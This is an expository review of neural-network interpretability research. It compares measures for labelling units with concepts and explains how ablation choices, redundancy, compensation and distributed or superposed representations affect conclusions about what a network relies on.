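In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a unit. They started with a concept that fitted the unit and made it too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random. In a separate test, they made it too broad by adding as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests, and they required this for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations.

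They also tested the measures on units whose concept is known, such as the output unit for a class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept, then checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Measure | Units whose score fell with half the labels | Units whose score fell with twice the labels | Result on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
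| Correlation between activation and concept | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | 0.76 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Share of strongly activating inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |

The last measure is essentially the one Gale and colleagues applied to the top 60 images. It cannot detect an overly broad label, because a unit that responds only to dogs also responds only to animals. AUC, which the paper lists as "inverse AUC", is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. The difference in mean activation is the numerator of the class selectivity index. Like AUC, it often fails to detect an overly narrow label, because removing half of a rare concept's labels at random barely changes the typical activation of images with or without the label.

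These results favour IoU over most of its rivals, which gives some support to Bau and colleagues' choice of measure. But they do not remove the ceiling, because in the test on known concepts Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the activation threshold for each set of units, whereas network dissection fixes it at 1%. They suggest that correlation did better because reducing activations to "active" or "inactive" discards information. Correlation needs no threshold, so it could give a good score to a unit that responds throughout a very common concept, and so move that unit from unlabelled to labelled. Oikarinen and colleagues did not repeat the 2020 comparison with correlation in place of IoU.

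### Labels from outside a fixed list

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) tried to fill the gaps in the list of concepts. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, they obtained masks from a segmentation model that outlines whatever the user names. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched each range.

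They first applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, using pictures that people had already annotated. In the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the new masks, 0.070 with the human annotations and 0.065 with masks from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary. The source of the masks therefore made little difference to how interpretable the units appeared on average. However, the new masks and the human annotations agreed on only 56% of the labels in that range, though some disagreements were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player".

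The mean IoU was about three times as high in the lowest activation range, at 0.21 to 0.22, although La Rosa and Gilpin consider many of the labels there uninformative. The search often returned the same concept, such as "building", when it found no real match. The scores are probably high because low activations cover larger areas, which overlap more by chance. Two random regions have an IoU of about 0.33 if each covers half the positions, but only about 0.005 if each covers 1%.

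The choice of concepts and pictures mattered more in a ResNet50 trained to recognise bird species. Across its 2,048 units, the fixed-vocabulary model gave a mean IoU of 0.029 in the highest range, with labels as general as "bird". A list of species, colours and body parts raised the mean to 0.077. When La Rosa and Gilpin used annotated pictures of everyday scenes, the mean was 0.052, and some units got labels that made no sense for a bird classifier, such as "pool table", which had an IoU of 0.328. In a study with 100 participants, the bird-specific labels averaged 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for the labels from everyday scenes.

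A better list can thus raise a typical unit from below 0.04 to above it. Some of the increase would occur even for a meaningless unit, because searching more concepts gives more chances of a match. But La Rosa and Gilpin give one example where the new concept clearly fits. A unit in the scene classifier responded to shops, but the original list had no such concept, so the search had given it a poor label, "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. Adding the missing concept improved the match.

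*LINE* uses generated images instead of masks. The researchers begin with ten ImageNet classes for each unit, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a more general concept. For one unit, this process replaced "pool table" with "weightlifting".

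On average, the language model supplied the final label for 25% of units. This figure measures how often the best available name was missing from the 1,000 classes, but not how many units were previously unlabelled. The procedure always returns its highest-scoring concept, so every unit gets a label, even if the unit is not interpretable.

The accuracy of these labels also depends on the measure. Their average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 and 0.82 for two methods that choose from a fixed list. Because AUC fails one of the two tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, the researchers also calculated the correlation between each unit's activation and another model's score for how well the image fitted the label. The average correlation was about 0.05, roughly twice that of the fixed-list methods but still very low. This may be partly because most images have nothing to do with any given label.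 Even so, the best label tested can leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

### Units that respond to an absence

The labelling methods above mainly identify features whose presence in a picture makes a unit fire. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) showed in *What is Missing?* that some units also fire more strongly when a feature is missing. For example, a unit with a positive weight from a detector of one feature and a negative weight from a detector of another can fire when the first feature is present and the second is absent.

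To test for this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier's output. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image. Some patches were random, and others came from parts of pictures that had activated the unit least.

| Patch added | Mean activation, VGG19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
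| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Covering a corner with a random patch changes the activation little, so the much larger drop with the least activating patches must come from what those patches contain. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the mean activation fell from −0.14 to −0.18 with random patches and to −0.24 with the least activating ones.

In a ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found units that responded to features of one class and were suppressed by features of a similar class. One unit supported the border collie class and was suppressed by patterns from Leonbergers, another dog breed. They illustrated this with a few units and did not measure how common such units are.

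The formulas of Mu and Andreas can include NOT, but they do not identify these units. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concept that followed NOT, mean activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch on the same units. NOT means only that the unit's active regions do not overlap with the concept, which can happen because the unit ignores the concept.

A unit of this kind may still get a label from the feature that excites it. But if it responds to dogs' snouts except when it also detects signs of a Leonberger, it will overlap less with "snout" than a simple snout detector does. Descriptions that include the inhibiting feature could therefore give labels to some units that now have none. Hesse and colleagues did not compare their units with dissection labels, so the number of such units is unknown.

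These units also complicate ablation. Setting an ordinary detector to zero sends later layers the value it would output for a picture without its concept. For the border collie unit, an output of zero can also mean that the picture contains features of a Leonberger.

### What drives a unit and what the unit drives

Pasting a patch into a picture and ablating a unit are both causal tests. Pasting a patch changes only the input, so it shows what activates the unit. Ablation changes only the network, so it shows what the unit affects downstream.

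The image edits in *LINE*, such as removing the volcano that activated one unit, belong to the first kind. The researchers show selected examples and acknowledge that the image editor sometimes left the object in place or distorted the rest of the picture, so a failed test does not prove that the label is wrong. Even a successful test does not prove that the classifier uses the unit.

The same problem arises with linear probes. Hayne and colleagues point out that probes pick out highly selective units as most important, but ablation is needed to test whether the network relies on them.

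Even an ablation may test the wrong outcome. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes units in an ImageNet-trained VGG16 that respond selectively to emotional pictures. Amplifying these units improved emotion recognition more than amplifying random ones did, and the researchers also conclude from lesions that the units have a function. But the network had not been trained to recognise emotions. The results show that the units carry useful information about emotion, but they don't show whether the network depends on them to recognise any ImageNet class.

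A researcher could connect the two tests by editing the volcano out of a picture, measuring how far the volcano class's score falls, and then restoring the unit to its original activation. If much of the lost score returned, the volcano would be influencing the answer through that unit.

The papers that propose new labels do not report how many classes depend on each relabelled unit, so it is uncertain how the new labels would affect the 2020 correlation between IoU and importance. The correlation would weaken if many units that only one class depends on turned out to detect rare concepts well, and it would strengthen if the relabelled units were mostly ones that many classes depend on, such as detectors of textures that the 2020 list left out.

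## Whether an accuracy drop shows what the network relies on

Researchers who ask whether interpretable units matter more usually measure a unit's importance by how much accuracy drops when it is ablated. But the drop also depends on what value replaces the unit's output, whether other units carry the same information, and how later layers respond to the change. Some large drops therefore overstate how much the network needs a unit, and some small drops understate how much it uses the unit's information.

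### The value that replaces the unit

Researchers usually replace a unit's output with zero, its mean output, or its output for another image chosen at random, which is called resampling. Suppose a unit outputs 8 on the 10% of images that show snow and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.8.

| Replacement | Images without snow | Images with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 stays 0 | 8 becomes 0 |
| Mean | 0 becomes 0.8 | 8 becomes 0.8 |
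| Resampled | 0 becomes 8 in one case out of ten | 8 becomes 0 in nine cases out of ten |

Setting a unit to zero, setting it to its mean and resampling its value all remove its information about the image, but replace it with different values. Zero leaves the unit's output unchanged on 90% of the images. The mean gives the network a weak signal of snow on every image, at a value the intact unit never produces. Resampling gives the network strong false evidence of snow on 9% of all the images.

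This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean activation. They tested this on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then used zero in all their ablation experiments. However, the comparison used cumulative ablations, where small errors from setting many units to their means can add up, so the result may not hold for a single unit.

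Ghorbani and Zou preferred to replace a unit's output with its mean because this keeps the average signal to the next layer the same. This makes sense for units that rarely output zero. If the snow unit output 6 on snow and 4 on everything else, zero would be unlike anything the later layers had received from it in training, while the mean of 4.2 would be close to normal.

Zero can be an unusual value for part of a network, so setting that part to zero can lower accuracy sharply even when the network relies little on the information it held. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) examines registers, which are extra elements that some vision transformers process alongside the patches of an image. Setting the registers to zero lowered classification accuracy by up to 36.6 points, but replacing them with mean values,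 random noise or the registers of other images kept accuracy within about 1 point of normal.

The networks therefore needed plausible values in the registers, but not the values from the particular image. A register holds a whole set of activations, so it is not a unit in the sense used here. But zeroing a unit can lead to the same error when zero is far outside the unit's normal range.

### Lost information and misleading values

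*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can harm a network's performance. In deletion, the network loses information that the component carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement value inserts false information. It may make the network treat one input like another, or it may conflict with the network's other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

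Only deletion shows what the component contributed. To isolate it as far as possible, Li and Janson fix the component at the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact network's output for the input x, and M(x, a) is its output when the component is fixed at a. L is a loss that grows as the two outputs move apart, and E is the average over the task's inputs. The loss that remains at a* is the component's measured importance. L compares outputs with those of the intact network, so a change counts as damage even where the original answer was wrong.

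No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage by this measure than the best constant, a*. Resampling draws a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Like zero, the mean and a resampled value, a* contains no information about the input, so any extra damage those replacements do must come from spoofing.

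There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the same method used to train the network's weights. They tested the result on GPT-2-small, a language model, using a task where the model must name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. They ablated attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of fully connected layers.

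For comparison, the researchers also replaced each component's value with its value for the same sentence with different names. This method, called counterfactual ablation, is less likely to disrupt the network because most of the sentence stays the same, but researchers must design suitable pairs of inputs for each task.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
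|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The correlations matter just as much for the dispute over units, because they show that the replacement value can change which components look most important. If it changed the ranking of a classifier's units in the same way, it could also change how importance correlates with selectivity or concept alignment.

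The percentages do not apply to image classifiers. An attention head has no output that normally means "nothing found", whereas zero means this for many units in a network that turns negative sums into zero. In GPT-2-small, replacing an output with zero typically did more damage than replacing it with its mean, the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### Replacement values and accuracy on one class

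Optimal ablation could also understate how much a unit matters to one class if the constant is chosen using only images of that class. Suppose a unit outputs 8 for waterfalls and 0 for other scenes. The constant that does least harm on waterfall images would be about 8. The network would still recognise the waterfalls with that constant in place, so the unit would appear unimportant, even though a constant 8 contains no information about the image.

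Accuracy would instead fall on other scenes, because the network would mistake some of them for waterfalls. A researcher should therefore choose the constant using images of all classes, or measure balanced accuracy, which counts false alarms as well as missed waterfalls. Setting the unit to zero has the opposite bias, because it makes every waterfall look as if its most typical feature were absent. The drop in class accuracy can then include some spoofing, even though zero is a normal value for the unit.

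The choice of replacement can matter even more when researchers test whether a few components are sufficient. *Through the Looking Glass*, a September 2026 study of transformers, compared zero, mean and resampled replacement on the same components. The three methods agreed to within seven points on whether the components were necessary. But when the researchers kept only those components and replaced everything else, the network's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling.

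Tests of sufficiency replace most units, so later layers receive mostly replacement values. Bau and colleagues set 492 of 512 units to zero to show that the remaining 20 were enough to recognise ski resorts. Zero is a more natural value in VGG-16 than in a transformer, but testing other values would show how much the result depends on using zero.

### Two units that do the same job

Even with a suitable replacement value, ablating a unit may not reveal that the network relies on it if another unit carries the same information. Leavitt and Morcos raise this redundancy as an objection to ablating single units. One response is to measure how units perform in combination.

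Suppose a network has two duplicate units, and its accuracy is 0.9 with either or both of them and 0.5 with neither. Ablating either unit alone then causes no drop in accuracy, although ablating both lowers it by 0.4.

The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou used to rank filters, gives credit to both. For unit i, it is

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain unit i. V(S) is the accuracy when the units in S are present and the other units are ablated, n is the number of units, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Dividing by this number gives each set size the same weight.

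If the rest of the network is held fixed, n is 2 for the duplicate units, and S is either empty or contains the other unit. Each unit's value is therefore

φ = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.9)] = 0.2

The two values add up to 0.4, the accuracy the pair provides. The next table compares this pair with two other kinds of pair.

| Pair | Accuracy with neither | With only one | With both | Drop when one is removed | Shapley value of each |
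|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both units are needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Each misleads without the other | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ablating units one at a time can overstate their importance as well as understate it. Suppose correct classification depends on two units together, and removing either one lowers accuracy by 0.4, the same as removing both. The separate drops add up to 0.8, twice the loss from removing the pair. If instead each unit causes errors only when the other is missing, removing one lowers accuracy but removing both does not.

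The Shapley value is 0.2 whether each unit has a perfect substitute or none, but comparing it with the drop from a single ablation distinguishes the two cases. The Shapley value of each unit is also small when there are many duplicates. With ten duplicates, a unit adds accuracy only if the other nine are absent, so each gets 0.4 / 10 = 0.04. A feature can therefore be vital to the network even though every unit that carries it ranks low.

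### Shapley values for thousands of filters

Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide a network's performance among its units that meets three conditions. A unit that never affects performance gets zero, and interchangeable units get equal values. If two performance measures are added together, a unit's value for the total is the sum of its values for each measure.

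Because of this last condition, a unit's overall Shapley value is the average of its values for the individual classes when every class has the same number of images. The overall value can therefore hide a large effect on one class, just as the overall accuracy drop can.

Inception-v3 has too many sets of filters to test them all, so Ghorbani and Zou put the filters in a random order, removed them one at a time, and recorded how much accuracy fell at each step. The average fall in accuracy from removing a filter, over many random orders, approaches that filter's Shapley value. They did not retrain the network after each removal because that would have taken too much computing time.

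Two shortcuts made the ranking faster to compute. The first was to stop removing filters in a given order once accuracy had fallen so low that further removals hardly mattered. The second was to keep sampling only filters whose place among the 100 most valuable was still uncertain. In SqueezeNet, the second shortcut cut the number of samples from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The resulting ranking was almost the same as the slower method's, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

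The Shapley ranking was better than single ablations at finding filters that mattered together. For carousels and three other classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values lowered class accuracy more effectively than removing the filters that had caused the largest drops when ablated alone. The Shapley ranking also did better than rankings by the size of the filters' weights or responses.

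Ghorbani and Zou also compared Shapley values with neuron conductance, which estimates a unit's importance from gradients. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value reduced Inception-v3 to random guessing, but it took about twice as many when filters were ranked by conductance. Accuracy on carousels was 8% after removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value and 40% after removing the top 20 by conductance.

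These results support the redundancy objection, because the accuracy drops from ablating single filters were a poorer guide to which filters the network could not lose. But Shapley values give equal weight to every size of set, so they include many networks that have lost a large share of their filters. Part of a filter's value may therefore come from damaged networks that nobody would use. A researcher who wants to know whether the intact network needs a filter still has to ablate it alone.

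### Redundant units and removable units

A redundant unit is not always safe to remove. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes redundancy from prunability. A set of units is prunable if removing it leaves the network's answers nearly unchanged. A unit is redundant if a weighted combination of other units in its layer reproduces its activation.

They show by construction that a network can have either property without the other. Suppose a unit with activation u has a weight of 2 to the next layer, so it contributes 2u. Adding an exact duplicate and changing the two weights to 51 and −49 leaves the network's output the same, because together the units still contribute 51u − 49u = 2u.

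Removing the second unit changes the contribution from 2u to 51u, which could ruin the network's answers. Removing both units changes it only to 0. Removing the second unit alone can therefore cause a large drop in accuracy even though the first carries exactly the same information, because the next layer's weights depend on both being present.

In another construction, the duplicate has an outgoing weight of zero, so the next layer doesn't use it. Removing the duplicate has no effect, while removing the original does as much harm as if there were no duplicate. Finding two units with the same activations is therefore not enough to predict what ablation will do.

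Casper and colleagues then measured both properties in trained networks whose layers ranged from a quarter to four times their usual width. They used ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and small fully connected networks on artificial data. In most cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. One exception was the number of redundant units in Inception-v3.

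AlexNets that differed only in the spread of their random starting weights developed different proportions of prunable and redundant units. Among networks trained on random labels, wider ones also developed more redundant units, so this redundancy is not a sign that a network generalises well.

These measurements do not show how many whole filters could be removed one at a time, because Casper and colleagues ablated random sets of units and treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit. They point out that a unit may be prunable alone but not together with others. Still, the growth with width means that researchers should not compare single-unit drops between a narrow network and a wide one as if the networks differed only in selectivity or interpretability.

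They also checked whether wider networks had less interpretable units. They generated images that strongly activated individual units and measured how smooth the images were, as a rough substitute for human judgement. The narrow and wide networks differed, but neither was consistently more interpretable across layers. This doesn't support the idea that redundant or prunable units are mainly the uninterpretable ones.

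### Compensation in later layers

A network may also make up for a missing unit without any change to its weights. Suppose a unit outputs 5 when it detects snow, and a unit in a later layer subtracts that output from a second snow signal, also 5. While the first unit works, the later unit outputs 5 − 5 = 0. If a researcher ablates the first unit, the later unit outputs 5 and can supply the missing evidence.

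In self-repair, a backup unit compensates when another unit is ablated. Unlike an ordinary duplicate, the backup is inactive in the intact network, so comparing activations would not reveal it. Self-repair is best known from transformer language models, and how much it affects single-unit ablations in convolutional classifiers is uncertain.

A researcher could test whether later units compensate for an ablated unit by recording whether they change in a way that supports the original answer. Holding those later units at their original activations would then show how large the accuracy drop would have been without compensation. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish compensation from ordinary redundancy. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together often reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate drops, which either compensation or redundancy could explain.

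### Recovery through retraining

The remaining weights can compensate during retraining, so a recovery in accuracy does not show that the network could perform as well without the missing part before retraining.

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that different tests can give different results, although they removed single weights rather than units. They used LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. They ranked the weights by size and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings shared at most slightly more than 25% of their weights, compared with about 10% for two unrelated rankings.

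When they then added the same amount to each of the largest 10% of ResNet-18's weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45 points, compared with about 6 points for a random 10%. Large weights thus mattered as a group, even though individual large weights were often not among the most important. Chen and colleagues warn that ablating a single weight in a ResNet changes accuracy so little that noise affects the ranking.

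For the retraining test, they set the weights in one size band to zero, kept them there, and trained the other weights for 20 epochs. It is unclear how much lasting damage removing the largest 10% of weights caused. The abstract gives a loss of 10–20%, but according to the results section, both ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance, and did not recover.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lost too much capacity. Lost capacity alone seems unlikely to explain why accuracy fell to chance, since engineers have often removed 90% or more of a network's weights, usually the smallest ones, and kept its accuracy. The removal may instead have left the ResNets in a state from which they could not recover in 20 epochs of training. In that case, the failure would not show that a network needs those particular weights to learn the task.

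When the researchers removed other bands, accuracy sometimes exceeded its original level, though the extra epochs of training may have contributed. The experiment provides little evidence about selective or concept-aligned units, because the largest weights belong to many units. To learn about those units, researchers would have to remove whole units that differ in interpretability, retrain, and compare how well the network recovers.

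### When removing units improves accuracy

Zhao and Zhang (2021) report an unusually large gain in their ablation study, *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet by how consistently each responded to one class, the hognose snake.

For each image, they took the positions in a unit's feature map from the strongest activation downwards. They treated each position as a link between its row number and its column number, and counted how many links they needed before the links enclosed a hole. If a unit responds to the class in an organised way, this count should vary little from one image to the next. They measured the variation as entropy:

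H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

P(x) is the share of images for which the count is x. A unit's score is the share of images in which a hole appears within the first 50 positions, divided by H. If that share is too low, the unit scores zero. The ranking does not use the network's answers, so chance errors after ablation cannot raise a unit's rank.

Zhao and Zhang then removed the units one after another without restoring them. When they started with the highest-ranked units, accuracy on the snake class fell from 0.58 to 0.09 after 17 removals. When they started with the lowest-ranked units, accuracy rose slowly to 0.92 until 96% of the layer was gone, then fell to zero as they removed the last few. They found the same sudden fall in all the other classes they sampled.

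Accuracy on pictures of hognose snakes rose from 0.58 with all 512 units in the layer to 0.92 with only about 20. This does not mean the network became a better classifier, because the measure counts only pictures of that snake. The removed units included those that supplied evidence for other classes, and without them the network may have labelled many other animals as hognose snakes.

The loss on the snake images shows the reverse effect. As Zhao and Zhang removed units, starting with the highest-ranked, the loss rose to 8.53, higher than the 7.26 with the whole layer removed. The remaining units presumably supplied evidence for other classes, so the network assigned high probability to wrong answers. Part of the damage from removing a unit can therefore come from the units that are left.

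Gains and losses can also depend on whether accuracy is measured on training or test images. Zhao and Zhang compared four versions of the network, including one with an accuracy of 0.95 on training images of the snake but 0.10 on test images. In the versions that had memorised most, adding units from the middle of the ranking raised accuracy on training images and lowered it on test images. They call these "overfitted units", but they added units cumulatively, so the label applies to the group and may not fit every unit in it.

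Ghorbani and Zou looked for harmful filters. Their SqueezeNet, which classified faces as male or female, was much less accurate on Black women than on other groups. They calculated each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the balanced set from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original set of faces fell slightly, so these filters had helped somewhat there.

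### What follows from a drop or a gain

A large drop in accuracy on held-out images is good evidence that the trained network depends on the unit's output in its present form. To show that it depends on the information in that output, a researcher should also try other replacement values. If accuracy still falls sharply with the constant that lowers it least, a misleading replacement value is unlikely to be the main cause.

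Another check is which classes lose accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues removed their waterfall unit, accuracy fell on waterfalls and on related classes such as fountains and hot springs. If the abnormal value had disrupted the network in general, it would probably have hurt unrelated classes just as much. The drop on waterfalls may still include some spoofing, because a zero from this unit counts as evidence that there is no waterfall.

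Even a drop of this kind does not show that no other unit has the information, that a network must learn such a unit, or that the unit's label explains why accuracy fell.

A small drop in accuracy shows that the network can classify almost as accurately without the unit, provided the test is sensitive enough to detect a larger drop. To conclude that the network does not use the unit's information, a researcher would have to remove all the units that carry that information and check that later layers have not compensated.

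If accuracy on a class rises when a unit is removed, the unit's output was causing errors on at least some of that class's images. This is a reason to check whether accuracy falls on other classes or datasets, and to count how many images from other classes the network now wrongly assigns to this one. There is good evidence that the network would be better without the unit only if accuracy also improves across all classes on new images.

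## Whether a single unit is the right thing to remove

Ablating a unit measures how much a network depends on that unit, which is the same as how much it depends on a concept only if the concept corresponds to exactly that unit. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the idea that single neurons correspond to interpretable variables the local representation hypothesis. He notes that some neurons seem to encode a specific concept, while many others have no clear match.

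The rival view is that a network represents a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of many units. Ablating one of those units would then remove part of the concept and part of every other concept that uses the unit.

### Two features in two units

The smallest example has two units that store two features, a and b, as

u₁ = (a + b) / √2 and u₂ = (a − b) / √2

Nothing is lost, because later layers can recover both features exactly:

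a = (u₁ + u₂) / √2 and b = (u₁ − u₂) / √2

When a is 1 and b is 0, both units output about 0.71. If a researcher ablates the first unit, later layers compute a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The ablation removes only half of a, and it makes b negative even though b was absent from the picture. To remove a alone, the researcher would have to subtract a/√2 from both units' outputs.

Accuracy may not reveal this damage. Suppose a stands for cats and b for dogs, and the network answers with whichever is larger. Without the first unit, a cat gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and a dog gives the reverse, so every answer is still correct. Without the second unit, cats and dogs both give a = b = 0.5, so the network can only guess. Judged by accuracy, only the second unit seems necessary for recognizing either class, although each unit carries half of each feature.

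The first unit also responds equally to cats and dogs, so its class selectivity is 0, even though both features are perfectly selective. Leavitt and Morcos had this possibility in mind when they looked for selectivity in combinations of units.

### What happens when the units are rotated

A random rotation similarly mixes all the units of a layer. In 2017, Bau and colleagues used one to compare two possible explanations for why some units are interpretable. The first is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so any set of directions would look as interpretable as the units. The second is that training aligns concepts with individual units in particular.

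Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 rotated coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the units. A network that reversed the rotation before the next layer would give the same answers as the original, but the rotated coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did. When they rotated the layer only part of the way, the number of matches fell with each increase in the rotation.

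Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. They judged both by the images that activated them most. Network dissection is a more demanding test because it scores each unit or combination on a whole collection of images.

A likely reason units are special is that the network turns negative sums into zero for each unit separately, so training does not treat all directions in a layer alike.

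Zhou and colleagues turned the same idea into an ablation test in 2018, using the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18. To ablate a random direction, they rotated the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero, reversed the rotation and let the network classify the images. Ablating a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than ablating a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that they magnified the scale of their graphs a thousandfold to show it.

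Both tests are evidence against the view that units are arbitrary directions. They are much weaker evidence that a unit is the best direction to remove, because a random direction is a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, removing a random direction removes on average only 1/256, or about 0.4%, of any given feature.

If a feature is spread evenly over four units, with a weight of ½ in each, ablating one of them removes (½)² = 25% of the feature, 64 times as much as removing the random direction does. Each unit would therefore seem far more important than the random direction, even though none carries the feature alone and removing the feature's own direction would remove all of it. A stronger test has to compare units with a direction learned from data.

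### Concepts that need several filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned a direction for each concept. They mainly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the labelled pictures from network dissection. For each of 682 concepts, they looked for weights w that would outline the concept from the filters' thresholded activations:

score at a position = Σ w_k × [A_k > T_k]

A_k is the activation of filter k at that position, T_k is the threshold that the filter's top 0.5% of activations exceed, and the bracket is 1 if A_k exceeds T_k and 0 if not. A position counts as part of the concept if the score is above zero. Network dissection is the special case in which one filter has all the weight.

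In a separate task, Fong and Vedaldi used the weights to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the picture. They fitted the weights and chose the best single filter on one set of pictures, then scored both on another. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single filter.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
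| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in the picture | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures behind the decline in the top row to concepts with very few training pictures and to objects that fill less than 1% of a picture, which are especially hard to outline from the coarse maps of later layers. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that single filters catch up in later layers.

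A subset of the filters in conv5 was enough to detect or outline a concept. Outlining worked best with the 8 most heavily weighted filters for materials and parts, the top 16 for objects and the top 128 for colours. Detection performance levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept.

Single filters remain a useful guide to these combinations. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, filters with a higher individual IoU also tended to receive a larger positive weight. But in many pictures containing dogs or trains, even the best filter for the concept did not overlap with it, often because the filter's activation never passed the threshold. These misses are not visible in an IoU computed over a whole collection of pictures.

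Concepts also shared filters. Filter 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of grazing animals and helps to outline sheep, horses and cows. This suggests another interpretation of the 2020 result that units important to many classes match concepts better. A unit may serve several classes because it helps represent several concepts, in which case its best-matching label describes only part of what it does.

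*Net2Vec* does not settle what an ablation should remove, however. Several filters can outperform one because their errors average out, even if each is a noisy detector of the same thing. Fong and Vedaldi also trained their own weights for combining the filters, so the weights show what information a layer contains, but the network's later layers may use different information. They did not ablate the directions they found.

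The directions also overlap. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the directions for detecting bedrooms and beds score 0.85, and those for bedrooms and headboards score 0.90. Removing the bed direction would remove much of the bedroom direction too. Different later units can respond to different, overlapping directions in the same layer, so the layer may have no single set of separate parts to remove.

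### More features than units

A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions interfere slightly. This is called superposition, and it works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time.

Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

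When only A is present, the reading is 1 along A's direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. If a later layer turns negative numbers into zero, only A's reading remains. When A and B are both present, their readings are only 0.5 each, so the scheme fails gradually as more features occur together.

Ablating the second unit does not change A. B and C both become (−0.5, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. Accuracy would drop for every class that depends on that distinction, and no single concept would describe what the unit did.

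A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) distinguishes this from superposition, in which a layer as a whole holds more features than it has units. A single unit can be polysemantic by accident, even in a network with random weights. The two units that stored cats and dogs were also polysemantic, though their layer held no more features than units. A unit that responds to both cats and cars is therefore not enough to show superposition.

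Anthropic also distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents a thing by combining independent features such as its colour and shape. Composition alone is not a reason to avoid ablating single units, because each feature can still have its own unit.

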